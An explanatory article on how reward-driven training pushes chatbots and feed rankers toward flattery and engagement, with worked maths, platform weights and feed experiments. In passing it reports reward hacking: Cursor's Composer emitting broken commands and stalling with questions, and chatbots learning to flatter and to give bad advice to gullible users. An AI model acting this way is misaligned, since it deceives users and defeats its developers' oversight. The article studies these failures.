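# How learning from reward leads systems to optimise engagement and persuasion

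## How a system learns from reward

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products to show a person, and chatbots write replies to a person's messages. Companies often train both on how people respond. A click, a minute of viewing, a thumbs-up or a return visit is converted into a score, and training adjusts the program to raise that score. The usual method is some form of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving scores for them, rather than by copying correct answers. For language models, the networks behind chatbots, the best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Systems trained this way sometimes end up flattering people, holding their attention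 or changing their minds, although nobody programmed them to do so.

### Agents, rewards and returns

Textbooks call the learner an *agent*. At each step the agent observes a *state*, such as what a person has watched so far or the conversation up to the latest message, and takes an *action*, such as choosing the next video or writing the next reply. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on the state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and it usually assigns probabilities to the possible actions, so the same message can get different replies. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. Training adjusts the policy to make the average reward as large as it can. Anything else the designers care about affects the result only if the reward reflects it.

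Where actions have consequences beyond the moment, the quantity to maximise is the *return*, which adds later rewards to the present one at a declining rate:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. Suppose a video feed can show a sensational clip that always gets one click but drives the viewer away, or a duller programme that gets a click half the time now and at every later step. The clip has a return of 1. The programme has an expected return of 0.5/(1 − γ), which is higher than the clip's when γ exceeds 0.5 and reaches 5 at γ = 0.9. The designer's choice of γ therefore determines which of the two the system learns to show, even though the clicks are the same.

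Many deployed systems treat each action separately rather than as part of a sequence. A *contextual bandit* (named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine) chooses one action based on the current situation, gets a reward, and ignores any effect on later situations. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified example from Cursor, a code editor whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The best policy therefore makes a suggestion only when p is above 0.25, a threshold that follows from the three rewards without the designers having to write it into the model.

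Chatbots are less obviously bandits, because a language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. But many implementations treat the whole reply as one action and apply no discount within it, as Lambert explains. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, describes freezing the conversation at some point and optimising only the next reply. This kind of training gives a reply no extra credit for making the user easier to please later. It can still produce replies that change people, if those replies also earn more reward immediately.

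### The policy gradient

The most common way of turning rewards into behaviour in language models is the *policy gradient*. The policy acts with some randomness, the training program records what each action earned, and actions that earned more than average become more likely while the rest become less so. In symbols:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (r - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

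Here θ is the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The bracket is the reward r minus the average r̄. The parameters move in that direction when the bracket is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative. Subtracting the average leaves the expected update unchanged and removes a good deal of noise, which matters because a single user's reaction is mostly noise.

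The formula does not take into account why an action did well. In the simpler algorithms, every token of a reply gets the same credit, so if a user approves of a reply that consists of a correct answer and a compliment, training makes both more likely. Over many conversations, the effects on irrelevant parts tend to cancel out, because those parts appear just as often in replies that did badly. But if replies with compliments earn more reward on average, for whatever reason, training still makes compliments more likely.

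### What deep networks add

A neural network uses the same parameters to produce all its outputs, so an update after one conversation also changes its behaviour in similar ones. This generalisation makes reinforcement learning with people practical. Almost no conversation occurs twice, so nobody could fill in a policy stored as a table with a row for every state. Generalisation also allows the system to carry a habit that some users reward into conversations with users who never rewarded it.

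A network can also respond to things that no designer listed. Jackson and colleagues recount that in 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, filtered its suggestions with a simple statistical formula. The formula had 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, so anyone reading it can see what the filter depends on. The Tab model instead works from its own learned representation of the code. If it contains an estimate of the chance that a suggestion will be accepted, that estimate is spread across its parameters without a label.

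The same ability applies to people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which chatbots came to treat users differently according to hints of gullibility in their background descriptions. The training procedure never told the chatbots which users would reward bad advice. They could learn to distinguish the two groups because the groups gave different feedback and the descriptions contained clues to which group a user belonged to.

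However, some changes during training do not come from the reward. When Nie and colleagues noticed that their model was using more emojis, they removed all emojis from its replies before scoring them, so that emojis could no longer increase the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to imitation, because a language model copies the style of earlier turns in a conversation, and those turns contained emojis.

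### Reward models

Training requires far more scores than people could provide, so companies train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the feedback a reply would get. They then use that prediction as the reward. Lambert compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, because it supplies the signal from which the agent learns.

Where people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better, the standard tool is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. The Bradley-Terry model gives each reply y to a message x a score r(x, y), and sets the probability that a person prefers y to a rival y′ at

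$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities. Training adjusts the network until its scores make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

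Users of a product seldom compare two replies, but their behaviour provides yes-or-no signals, such as whether they press thumbs-up or write back. Nie and colleagues trained classifiers, networks that output the probability of a yes, to predict such signals. One predicted whether the user would give a thumbs-up, and another whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Training minimises −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)], where s is 1 when the signal occurs and 0 when it does not, and p is the predicted probability. This quantity is small when p is high for the yeses and low for the noes. Williams and colleagues instead used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs no separate model and trains the chatbot itself on single replies labelled thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

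A reward model only roughly predicts the judgments of the people it replaces. In the *CharacterFlywheel* tests, Meta's latest preference model agreed with human annotators on about 75% of pairs of responses from stored conversations and 65% of pairs from live chats, where guessing would give 50%. Earlier versions did worse on comparisons that annotators made after the model's training had ended, with 55–60% agreement on stored conversations and 50–55% on live chats. This may be partly because the chatbot and the conversations kept changing.

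Even a reward model that copied raters' preferences perfectly would carry over their tastes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a Bradley-Terry model will favour replies that endorse a user's false belief over replies that correct it. It does so when the endorsing reply's log-odds of winning (the logarithm of the odds), averaged over comparisons between the two kinds of reply, are positive. A simple count of wins can therefore mislead. Suppose endorsement wins nine comparisons out of ten, each by 55% to 45%, and loses the tenth by 99% to 1%. The nine narrow wins contribute about 0.2 each and the heavy loss −4.6, so the average is negative and the reward model favours correction. Strong objections from a few raters, or to a few replies, can outweigh a mild preference shared by many.

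### The KL penalty and a worked example

Left to itself, a policy that maximises a learned reward can drift a long way from the fluent, sensible model that it started as. Designers therefore often subtract a charge for the distance travelled. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL: take the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's new probability and its old one, and average it over the replies that the new policy produces. The policy then maximises

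$$\mathbb{E}[r] - b \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π_ref, the *reference policy*, is normally the model before this stage of training and b is the coefficient that sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/b}$$

Each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. Physicists call this the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

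Suppose that, before training, a chatbot answers a certain kind of message plainly half the time and with flattery the other half. The plain answer gets a thumbs-up from 5% of users and the flattering answer from 6%. A thumbs-up counts as 1 and its absence as 0, so the expected rewards are 0.05 and 0.06. This is an example of a bandit with a KL penalty. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies the general setting, in which a learner picks an action, receives a noisy reward, and incurs a penalty for departing from a known reference policy. By the formula above, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.01/b).

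| KL coefficient b | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Share of flattering answers | Overall thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 1 | 50% | 5.50% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 5.52% |
| 0.01 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 5.73% |
| 0.002 | 148 | 99.3% | 5.99% |
| 0.001 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 6.00% |

When the penalty is weak, a slight preference in the feedback leads the system to give the favoured answer almost every time. The extra flattery raises approval by only half a percentage point, and 94 users in 100 still press nothing. The result would be the same if the two answers pleased 90% and 91% of users, because the formula uses only the difference between them. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and that a penalty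 coefficient of 0.001 leaves effectively a single answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this collapse comes from maximising expected reward. The penalty only counteracts it, and somebody has to choose its strength.

In a small trial, a difference of one point in a hundred would be indistinguishable from noise. By the usual standards of statistical testing, a researcher would need about 8,000 answers of each kind to detect it reliably. By comparison, Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day.

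The example is idealised, since real training stops short of the exact optimum. The result also depends on the starting point. If only one answer in a thousand is flattering at first, a coefficient of 0.002 raises the share to 13%, rather than 99%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for a given gap in reward, the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's starting frequency, so a model that almost never flatters has little for training to amplify. The coefficient's effect also depends on the scale of the reward. In *Lecture 10* of his course on the subject, Lambert cites an open training codebase that uses 0.05. With thumbs-up probabilities as the reward, that coefficient would move flattery from 50% to 55%. With Bradley-Terry scores one point apart, it would multiply the odds of flattery by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

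KL penalties have also become less common. Lambert reports that developers now use a small fixed coefficient or none, and that the makers of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 dropped the penalty. This is weaker evidence about flattery than it may seem, because these two developers were training models to use tools and complete tasks. They often used rewards that a program can verify, which are much less prone to failing under optimisation pressure than a learned model of approval. Meta kept a KL penalty for its social chatbots.

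Shapira and colleagues tested whether flattery does earn more reward. They took factual questions from SycophancyEval, an existing test set, in versions where the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the chatbot's first answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Correction had the higher average score on most questions, but agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them. When they sampled several replies from a chatbot and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more frequent on the questions where it had scored higher and less frequent on the others.

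The worked example does not require the system or its makers to intend to please or persuade anyone. The makers may have thought of the thumbs-up as a sign of a helpful answer. The update rule multiplies probabilities by a function of the reward, and it would do the same if the two answers differed only in punctuation. Williams and colleagues trace manipulative behaviour to imperfect feedback and expect it to appear whichever optimisation method a developer uses. A capable model might also come to reason about how to please people, but the update rule does not depend on such reasoning.

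### Proxies and reward hacking

A thumbs-up is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of what they want. A reward model predicts that proxy, and Lambert calls the model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". *Reward hacking* is raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the designers' purpose.

Sometimes a system learns unwanted behaviour because of how its attempts are scored. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two cases from Composer, Cursor's coding agent. The agent works by issuing commands to read files or run programs, and the engineers at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid command. Composer began to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. The policy gradient can produce this behaviour without the agent working anything out, although the engineers write that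 it "figured out" the trick. Training lowered the probability of failed attempts but not of broken commands, so the share of broken commands grew. Counting them as failures solved the problem. In the other case, Composer asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The rate of editing fell steeply until the engineers changed the reward.

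Meta made the opposite error and rewarded clarifying questions too little. Its users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked such a question and gave it to the final answer, so Nie and colleagues found that their thumbs-up model scored long answers above questions. Neither company had decided how much a clarifying question should be rewarded. Meta's users also tended to give their thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good-nights are common, and the model came to score flattery highly. Because of such faults, the team did not use the thumbs-up model directly as a reward in reinforcement learning and used it only to help select training examples.

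A reward model can also fail because training pushes the policy towards responses that the model scores inaccurately. The reward model for user traffic scored version 12 of Meta's chatbot above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons. Successful versions had usually won between 50% and 65%. Meta then ran an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product. Engagement depth, a measure of how much active users use the chatbot, was 2.9% lower with the new version. The team afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

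The flattering chatbot in the worked example differs from all these cases because the measurement has no defect to repair. Users really did press the button more often, and a reward model that predicted their approval more accurately would produce the same flattery. The flattery persists because users can approve of an answer that doesn't serve them well.

### The loop from response to retraining

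The policy gradient is accurate only for actions that come from the current policy. Each update makes the old data slightly out of date, which gives companies a reason to release the new version to users and collect fresh responses. Cursor takes an hour and a half to two hours to release a new version of Tab and gather the data for the next step. For Composer, the engineers collect billions of tokens of interaction, convert users' reactions into rewards, adjust the model, test it for regressions and release it, as often as every five hours. Meta's cycle is slower and uses reward models and paid annotators, but it also trains each version on responses to the previous one.

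Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes reward hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do will object, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. They say this holds "if our reward truly captures what users want". That condition is plausible much of the time for a code editor, because users tend to notice broken code. But a user who enjoys a compliment has no reason to object, and their thumbs-up is used in the next round of training as evidence of a good answer.

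Repeated rounds of training can also weaken the KL penalty if each round measures distance from the latest version of the model instead of the original. At Meta, the reference policy is a moving average of earlier versions, so it shifts somewhat during training. Suppose that in the worked example the reference is reset to the latest model after each round, and b stays at the fairly cautious value of 0.01. Each round then multiplies the odds of flattery by 2.72. Flattery's share rises from 50% to 73% after one round, 88% after two, 95% after three and 99.3% after five, the same as after a single round with b at 0.002.

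## What platforms measure and how it differs from what users want

Unlike a chatbot trained only on thumbs-ups, a social media feed has dozens of signals to use, such as whether people like, reply to, share, linger on, hide or report a post. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each signal, and that decision strongly affects what people see.

### The weighted score

When a person opens a feed, a ranking model takes each post that the feed might show and estimates the probability that this person will like it, reply to it, and so on. The program multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products, and favours the posts with the highest totals:

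$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a\, P(a)$$

Here P(a) is the predicted probability of action a, and w_a is its weight. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, much as Meta's classifiers learn to predict a thumbs-up. The company chooses the weights. Behavioural data can show how often people reply, but not how much a reply should count relative to a like.

Suppose a feed has room for one more post, either a friend's holiday photo or a stranger's provocative political claim. A like has a weight of 0.5.

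| | Holiday photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 3% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 2% |
| Score if a reply has weight 2 | 0.070 | 0.055 |
| Score if a reply has weight 5 | 0.100 | 0.115 |

The order reverses once the reply weight passes 3.5, although neither the viewer nor the predictions have changed. Negative signals can reverse it again. Suppose the "not interested" button has a weight of −43.2, and the chance of pressing it is 0.1% for the photo and 0.2% for the political post. With the reply weight still at 5, the photo scores 0.057 and the political post 0.029. The photo returns to the top, even though at most 2 viewers in 1,000 would press the button on either post.

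### From clicks to watch time to comments

YouTube's early recommendations relied heavily on clicks. This favoured misleading titles and thumbnails, because a click counted the same whether the viewer stayed for ten seconds or ten minutes. In 2012 the company switched to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%. The company accepted the loss because it thought watch time was closer to what people valued.

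Three Google engineers, Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, explained in 2016 how the ranking network estimated watch time. They trained it to distinguish videos that people clicked from videos that people passed over, but made each clicked video count in proportion to the time that the viewer spent on it. If N people see a video's thumbnail, k of them click, and their viewing times add up to T, the network learns odds of

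$$\frac{T}{N-k}$$

Clicks are rare, so N − k is nearly N and the odds are close to the average viewing time per thumbnail shown. If 20 of 1,000 people shown a video click and watch for 100 seconds each, its odds are 2,000/980, or 2.04, against a true average of 2 seconds. A deceptive video that 60 of 1,000 people click and abandon after 10 seconds has odds of 600/940, or 0.64, so it ranks lower despite getting three times as many clicks.

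Watch time still counts a minute that somebody later regrets the same as any other. Facebook made a different correction in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive viewing. He said he expected time spent on the site to fall. In 2021 Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of *The Wall Street Journal* used internal documents to report how Facebook scored these interactions. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. A furious argument under a news story could therefore score highly, because it contains many substantial comments. Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now spread further, and in 2020 the company cut the weight of the "angry" emoji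 to zero.

Zuckerberg expected the 2018 change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook, so it was probably not simply an attempt to capture more attention. The company tried to measure something that mattered more to its users, chose comments as the proxy, and got more of whatever produces comments.

### X's published weights

Twitter is the only large platform that has published its ranking weights. It released part of its ranking code in 2023. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, judged the release heavily redacted and incomplete, and likened the weights to Facebook's. *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* (Partridge, 2026) lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, or 150 times that of a like. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed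 us its algorithm* describes the large weight on predicted negative feedback as a good thing, because it meant that people could improve their feeds by marking what they did not want.

In January 2026 the company, by then called X, published a new ranker based on Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. The ranker predicts a person's reactions from their history of likes, replies, time spent, blocks and mutes (heise online, *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*). In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers complained that the release did not help anyone trying to understand how X worked. The release left out the ranker's weights, which X added on 13 August 2026 in an update that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger. The fullest list of the weights is in Antipov's Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка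 в 40 раз* (2026). The last column below shows what chance of each action would change the score as much as a 5% chance of a like.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Chance that matches a 5% chance of a like |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% |
| Repost | 1 | 2.5% |
| Follow the author | 4 | 0.63% |
| Reply, quote or send by private message | 5 | 0.5% |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.13% |
| Block the author | −31.2 | 0.08% |
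| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.06% |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | 0.04% |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% |

Trade-press summaries such as *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) described the weights as points per action, and a rumour spread that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a correction to the code the next day. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take that action, not the number of past likes or reports. On average, a viewer is over a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts 0.012.

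A large weight is therefore partly a conversion of units, which makes it harder to infer a company's priorities from its weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's walk through the code, quotes no general theory of value behind the numbers. Copying a link may get its weight partly because it takes more effort than tapping a heart, but the code's comments also give rarity as a reason, since rare actions need large multipliers to affect the ranking at all. Conversely, viewing time has a weight of only 0.004 per second, but if the model feeds plain seconds into the sum, six expected seconds would add 0.024, about as much as a 5% chance of a like.

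After computing the sum, X's program multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625 and of a third by 0.4375, down to a floor of 0.25. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, occasionally lifts a post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place, and spreads similar posts apart. If the viewer and author follow each other, the reply weight for the author's original posts rises from 5 to 20. These rules give up some predicted engagement now, presumably because the company believes that a repetitive feed with no room for newcomers would do worse over time.

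X keeps changing the weights in its ranking. Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of the chatbot Claude, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that in early December 2026 a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72. Mick presents this as a heavier penalty for unwanted posts. The penalty is heavier relative to copied links, which still have a weight of 20, but since August it has fallen from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like. X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies, and according to its description of the label, the ranking ignores predicted replies to such posts. Mick could not confirm that X had switched this rule on, because one setting is not in the public code.

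That uncertainty applies to the whole release. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reproduces an interview in which Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said people would be "fairly shocked" at how much the company was publishing. Slashdot readers replied that nobody outside X can check whether its servers run the published settings. The code is good evidence of how engineers build such a score, but somewhat weaker evidence of what a particular person saw on a given day.

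### Why behaviour can misreport wants

Every term in the sum is a prediction of what a user will do. Using the sum to decide what to show users assumes that their behaviour roughly matches what they want.

Anger is an obvious case where engagement differs from what users want. When someone replies to a post to denounce it, a system that gives replies a positive weight will show them more posts of that kind. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues. The researchers asked each user about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in the user's two X feeds on the same values. One feed contained posts from accounts the user followed, and the other contained posts selected by the algorithm. Posts that clashed with the user's values were more likely to be amplified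 into the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. Bernstein's explanation is that people engage both with posts they agree with and with posts that anger them, and that platforms treat the two kinds of engagement alike.

People choose whom to follow, so the accounts they follow should fit their values better than strangers do. A feed that brings in strangers for any reason would therefore look worse by this measure. The study also did not assign people to feeds at random. It documents a mismatch, and anger is a plausible explanation but not the only one.

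Habit and impulse cause a second kind of error, even when content provokes no anger. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled this mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Economists normally infer what people want from what they choose, but in this model a user's choices are inconsistent because they come from two selves, an impulsive one that reacts to the next item and a reflective one that cares whether the time was well spent. The platform aims to maximise the user's utility, meaning the value that the reflective self gets, but it can see only engagement.

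A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong. Each post takes time that the user values at one unit. The first five posts of the day are worth two units each, so their net value is five, and later posts are worth nothing. The reflective self would stop after the fifth post, but after that post and each later one, the impulsive self keeps scrolling with probability p. The session therefore lasts 5 + p/(1 − p) posts on average, and its expected net value is 5 − p/(1 − p). The reflective self knows this and opens the app only if the expected net value is positive.

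| Posts worth seeing | Chance of scrolling on by impulse | Average posts per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 75% | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 80% | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 90% | 0 (would be 14) | 0 (would be −4) |
| 8 | 50% | 9 | 7 |

From the first row to the third, the platform makes its feed progressively harder to stop using. Each change lengthens the session, so it would pass an A/B test on engagement, but it also makes the session less valuable to the user. Past a probability of five in six, the user stops opening the app. In the full model, too, some changes raise engagement steadily until users abruptly quit "cold turkey", and some users spend long sessions on a platform but get very little from them.

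The platforms in the third and last rows have the same session length. One reached it by making the feed more compulsive and the other by finding three more posts worth seeing, which gives its users seven times as much value. Session length data can't be used to distinguish the two. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point about content in general, which they model as a space where a platform can move in many directions. Whether more engagement makes users more or less happy depends on the direction, so we need to know what a platform changed to judge whether the increase is good.

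High retention doesn't prove that a platform serves its users well, though the industry could cite it as a defence because people who get nothing from a product should eventually leave. In the example, the user loses three quarters of the value between 50% and 80% but still comes back every day, and leaves only at the end. Leaving may also be harder than the model assumes if the user's friends, customers or news are only on that platform.

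### Asking people instead

If behaviour misleads, a platform could ask its users what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested both approaches on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a pre-registered audit, meaning they committed to the analysis in advance. They compared the tweets selected by the engagement ranking with those in a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest first. The engagement ranking amplified emotional tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them.

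This is more direct evidence of a gap than the value scores, because the people who saw the tweets judged them. But it covers only political tweets, and a ranking that serves someone badly on politics could still work for them on other topics, such as football.

Milli and colleagues then explored ranking the feed by users' stated preferences. Anger, partisanship and hostility to the other side fell, but the ranking may have favoured material that agreed with users' existing views. Epstein's team expects a similar problem with its browser extension, which reorders a feed by the user's declared values and could echo personal tastes. People who dislike being provoked may also dislike being contradicted, and a questionnaire does not separate these two dislikes.

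Stated preferences can be wrong in other ways. A person may say in a survey that they want documentaries because they would like to be someone who watches them. The two-selves model defines a person's true preferences as those of their reflective self, which is a substantial assumption. Someone who watches silly clips after a hard day and later disapproves did not obviously make a mistake by watching them.

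Survey answers are also scarce. A viewer produces dozens of behavioural signals in a session without trying, but fills in a survey only occasionally, if at all. YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and, according to Goodrow, trained a model on those ratings to predict how everyone else would have answered. Like a reward model's score, the prediction only estimates a person's rating, which is itself a proxy for what they want.

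Once answers affect reach, people have a reason to answer strategically. An organised group could rate down its opponents. X's ranking code limits one form of this by counting a negative reaction only if the post appeared in the person's own home feed. Antipov explains that a crowd that follows a link from a group chat and reports the post there should not have the same effect as people who report it from their feeds. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds that mass reports might still influence moderation or the model's training. Behavioural signals can be gamed too, as posts that fish for replies show, so both kinds of measurement have this problem. This is a reason to use several signals that fail in different ways, which is roughly what X's list of weights already does.

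### Experiments that change people's feeds

Audits show what a ranking selects. Researchers need randomised experiments to find out how it affects people, changing some users' feeds and leaving others' unchanged.

The largest such experiments took place around the 2020 US election. In a study published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, moved randomly chosen users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months, in samples of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. People on the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. In a companion experiment on about 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut material from like-minded sources by about a third, and attitudes again did not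 detectably change.

Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the algorithmic feed in the experiment was not the usual one, because Meta had made emergency changes to it around the election to reduce misinformation. This is one objection to the conclusion many people drew from the results, that feed algorithms have little political influence.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, raised a different possibility, that the algorithm affects people mainly when they first start using it. Everybody in the Meta study had been using the algorithm for years, so switching it off would then show nothing, however large the original effect was. The researchers could test this on X because in 2023 its users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. About 76% of the participants were on the algorithmic feed when the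 study began and 24% were on the chronological one. Without X's cooperation, the researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed, and surveyed them again about seven weeks later. In total, 4,965 people finished the study.

Only 1,206 people started on the chronological feed. Those the experiment moved to the algorithm became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations on a combined measure. A standard deviation is the typical spread between people, so this is a small shift. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. An index of all the questions on policy and current events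 moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

Among the 3,759 people who started on the algorithm, those the experiment moved off it showed no such change. Their index differed by 0.017 from that of those who stayed, a difference well within what chance would produce. The group that started on the algorithm was three times as large as the other, so having too few participants does not explain the null result. The result also agrees with Meta's.

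The researchers trace the difference to the accounts that people follow. A browser extension recorded what participants saw. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithm cut posts from news organisations from 27% of the feed to 11%, raised those from political activists from 22% to 27%, and favoured conservative posts somewhat more than liberal ones. People new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feed. That feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People still follow these accounts after turning the algorithm off, so most of its effect remains.

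This is a good explanation but not an established one. Participants who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and keener on news than the rest. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the difference, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, might lead people both to avoid an algorithm and to react to it differently. The results are also limited evidence on whether maximising engagement favours conservative posts in general, because they come from one platform in one summer and depend on its owner's preferences. However, an earlier study had found a tilt to the right on Twitter in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought it.

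The algorithm raised engagement among newcomers but had no detectable effect on their reported wellbeing. This could be because the extra use was worth roughly the time it took, or because a question about life satisfaction is too general to detect the effect of a change of feed. The result doesn't support the idea that people benefit more when they engage more, or the idea that seven weeks of a more engaging feed makes them miserable.

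The experiments' results differ most clearly on hostility between parties. Neither Meta's experiment nor the one on X found that switching feeds changed *affective polarisation*, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. But Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did find a change in a study published in *Science* in 2025. They gave about 1,250 X users a browser extension that reordered the algorithmic feed, moving posts with partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up for some people and down for others. Within ten days, people shown fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people shown more felt about two points colder.

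These findings are compatible if the effect depends on which posts change. Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. X's algorithm showed more posts from activists but also more entertainment, which rose from 42% to 52% of posts. Piccardi's extension changed only the kind of post most likely to matter. A null result for a whole feed would then reflect that feed's particular mix of posts. It would not show that the feed's ranking, or one with different weights, is harmless.

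If the explanation based on followed accounts is right, leaving a platform should have a larger effect than switching feeds. Studies in which people leave a platform give this mixed support. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Deactivating it before the 2020 election lowered reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

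All these study designs would miss several possible effects. Party loyalty forms over decades, so it may not change in seven weeks or three months even if a feed eventually affects it. Most participants had also used algorithmic feeds for years before the experiments began, as had the friends and commentators the control group heard from.

The most serious limit of experiments that randomise readers is that they miss any effect on what authors write, however large, because both groups of readers get posts from the same authors. When a few thousand readers move to a different feed, authors still write for the ranking that everyone else has. When a platform changes the weights for everyone, authors have reason to write different posts. Facebook's researchers saw publishers and political parties adjust after 2018, and X has labels for posts that fish for replies because authors learned what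 its score rewards.

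## How recommender systems learn from users' responses over time

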